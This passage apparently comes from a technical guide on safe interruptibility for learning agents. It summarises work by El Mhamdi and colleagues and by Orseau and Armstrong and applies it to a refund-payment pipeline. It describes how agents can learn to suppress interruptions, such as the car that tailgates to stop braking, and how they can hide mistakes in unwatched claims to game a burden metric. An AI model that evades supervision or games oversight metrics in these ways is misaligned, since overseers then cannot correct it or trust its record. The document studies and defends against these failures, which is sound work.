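An agent in a pipeline can also learn from interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car, which nobody has ever interrupted, learns to follow too closely because this keeps Adam from braking. Adam can still press his brake, but he is now too afraid of a collision to use it.

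Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best possible behavior, which is hard to define when each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues require only that the agents keep trying every action in every situation, and that the way each agent updates its values after a given action not depend on how often interruptions happen.

The effect of interruptions then depends on what an agent can observe. A joint-action learner observes every agent's action and keeps a separate value for each combination. An independent learner observes only its own action. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, but people often force the second agent to choose 1. If the first agent is an independent learner, it finds that 0 seldom earns a point and assigns it a low value, although 0 would be just as good without the interruptions.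 A joint-action learner records that 0 earns a point when the other agent chooses 0 and doesn't when it chooses 1, which remains true however often people interrupt.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners using Q-learning meet their definition and that independent learners do not. But joint-action learning is often impractical because the number of combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of agents. For independent learners, they propose a signal that tells every agent when any agent has been interrupted. All the agents then leave that step out of their training. In the remaining steps, the relation between actions and rewards is the same as it would be without interruptions.

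Deleting interrupted steps from the training data works only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the action turns out. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that if people mark a step as interrupted whenever it leads to a particular situation, deleting those steps teaches the agent that the situation can't happen. Suppose 10 of 100 payments are wrong and the supervisor reverses all 10 after seeing the bank's report. Deleting them leaves 90 correct payments, so the payment agent appears never to make a mistake. The same selection bias arises when a supervisor reviews only disputed claims.

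### Learning from the correction but not from the stop

DAgger and Airbnb treat the moments when people step in as especially valuable data, while El Mhamdi and colleagues delete them. The two approaches rest on different assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already chosen the right reward, so an interruption contains no information about the task. In their example, the rain has nothing to do with how well the robot carries boxes. Someone who trains on corrections assumes that the agent is doing something wrong and that the supervisor knows what it should do.

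Whether an agent should learn from an interruption depends on the reason for it. If the supervisor stops the payment agent because the bank's system is down, the agent has nothing to learn. If the supervisor stops the $480 payment because one chair broke, the agent should learn from the stop, but Q-learning would go on valuing that payment at 10 points. The log therefore needs to include the reason for each stop, so that the shop can remove stops unrelated to the agent's work from the training data.

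For the rest, the shop has to decide how a stopped payment should count in training:

- *As a failure to finish.* The agent then earns less whenever someone stops it, even if its work was right, and gains from being harder to stop.
- *Not at all.* This removes the penalty for being stopped, but also removes the mistakes that the supervisor caught.
- *By the supervisor's ruling.* The proposed $480 counts as wrong and $120 as right, just as they would if nobody had interrupted.

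Only scoring by the ruling teaches the agent the right amount without penalizing a correct payment because someone paused it. But mistakes that nobody catches have to count as wrong too. If an unnoticed $480 payment earns full marks, the agent still gains by hiding a mistake. Random audits reduce this advantage but don't remove it, since the shop can't check every claim.

For the same reason, the burden formula would make a poor training reward. If a supervisor watches 200 of 1,000 claims and intervenes in 20, the burden is (200 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.24. An agent that made as many mistakes, but only in claims nobody watched, would lower the burden to 0.20. Zavattari and colleagues used burden more safely, to evaluate their agents, and reported total failures alongside it.

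Imitating corrections avoids part of the problem. HG-DAgger's learner earns no reward for finishing, so a takeover does not reduce its reward. But the gemma model shows that imitation can weaken supervision even without an incentive, because the supervisor has fewer chances to step in when a model stops sending questions.

In a pipeline, the shop also has to decide which agent should learn from a correction. The correction to the $480 refund belongs in the intake agent's training data, paired with the customer's letter. The payment agent did its step correctly, so the shop should leave the interrupted step out of that agent's training data. Otherwise the agent might learn that it's bad to issue large refunds or to wait for approval. Dividing the data this way is a reasonable reading of the theory, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a pipeline of language models.

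### How far the theory applies to LLM agents

If an LLM agent's weights stay fixed while it works, its behavior can change only through its instructions, conversation and stored notes. The risk that Orseau and Armstrong describe, that an agent learns through training to avoid interruptions, arises when a developer uses records of interrupted runs for reinforcement learning.

The proofs don't cover that case. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a limited number of situations, a table with a value for each action, and enough time to try every action in every situation repeatedly. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn in any predictable environment a computer could simulate, but this agent needs unlimited time. Reinforcement learning for language models usually adjusts the probabilities of the model's responses directly, an approach called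 policy search. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and warn that a network may adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions push it into.

Safe interruptibility covers only what an agent learns from being stopped. It doesn't make the agent obey a halt notice, so the orchestrator still has to enforce the stop.

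A supervisor does not always want an agent to ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a machine that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. The machine should prepare for this, for instance by not starting a long job at 1:55, but it has no reason to if it acts as if no interruption will ever come. Similarly, a payment agent should hold doubtful refunds until Monday if its supervisor leaves on Friday afternoon. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled stops need a completely different solution.

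Their definition suggests a test that doesn't require a proof. After each round of training, the shop can give the agent the same past claims twice in a sandbox, once with a supervisor who may stop it and once with nobody watching. The amounts, the order of the steps and the number of separate payments should match. If the agent pays faster or splits more refunds when someone can stop it, the training has taught it to avoid the supervisor.
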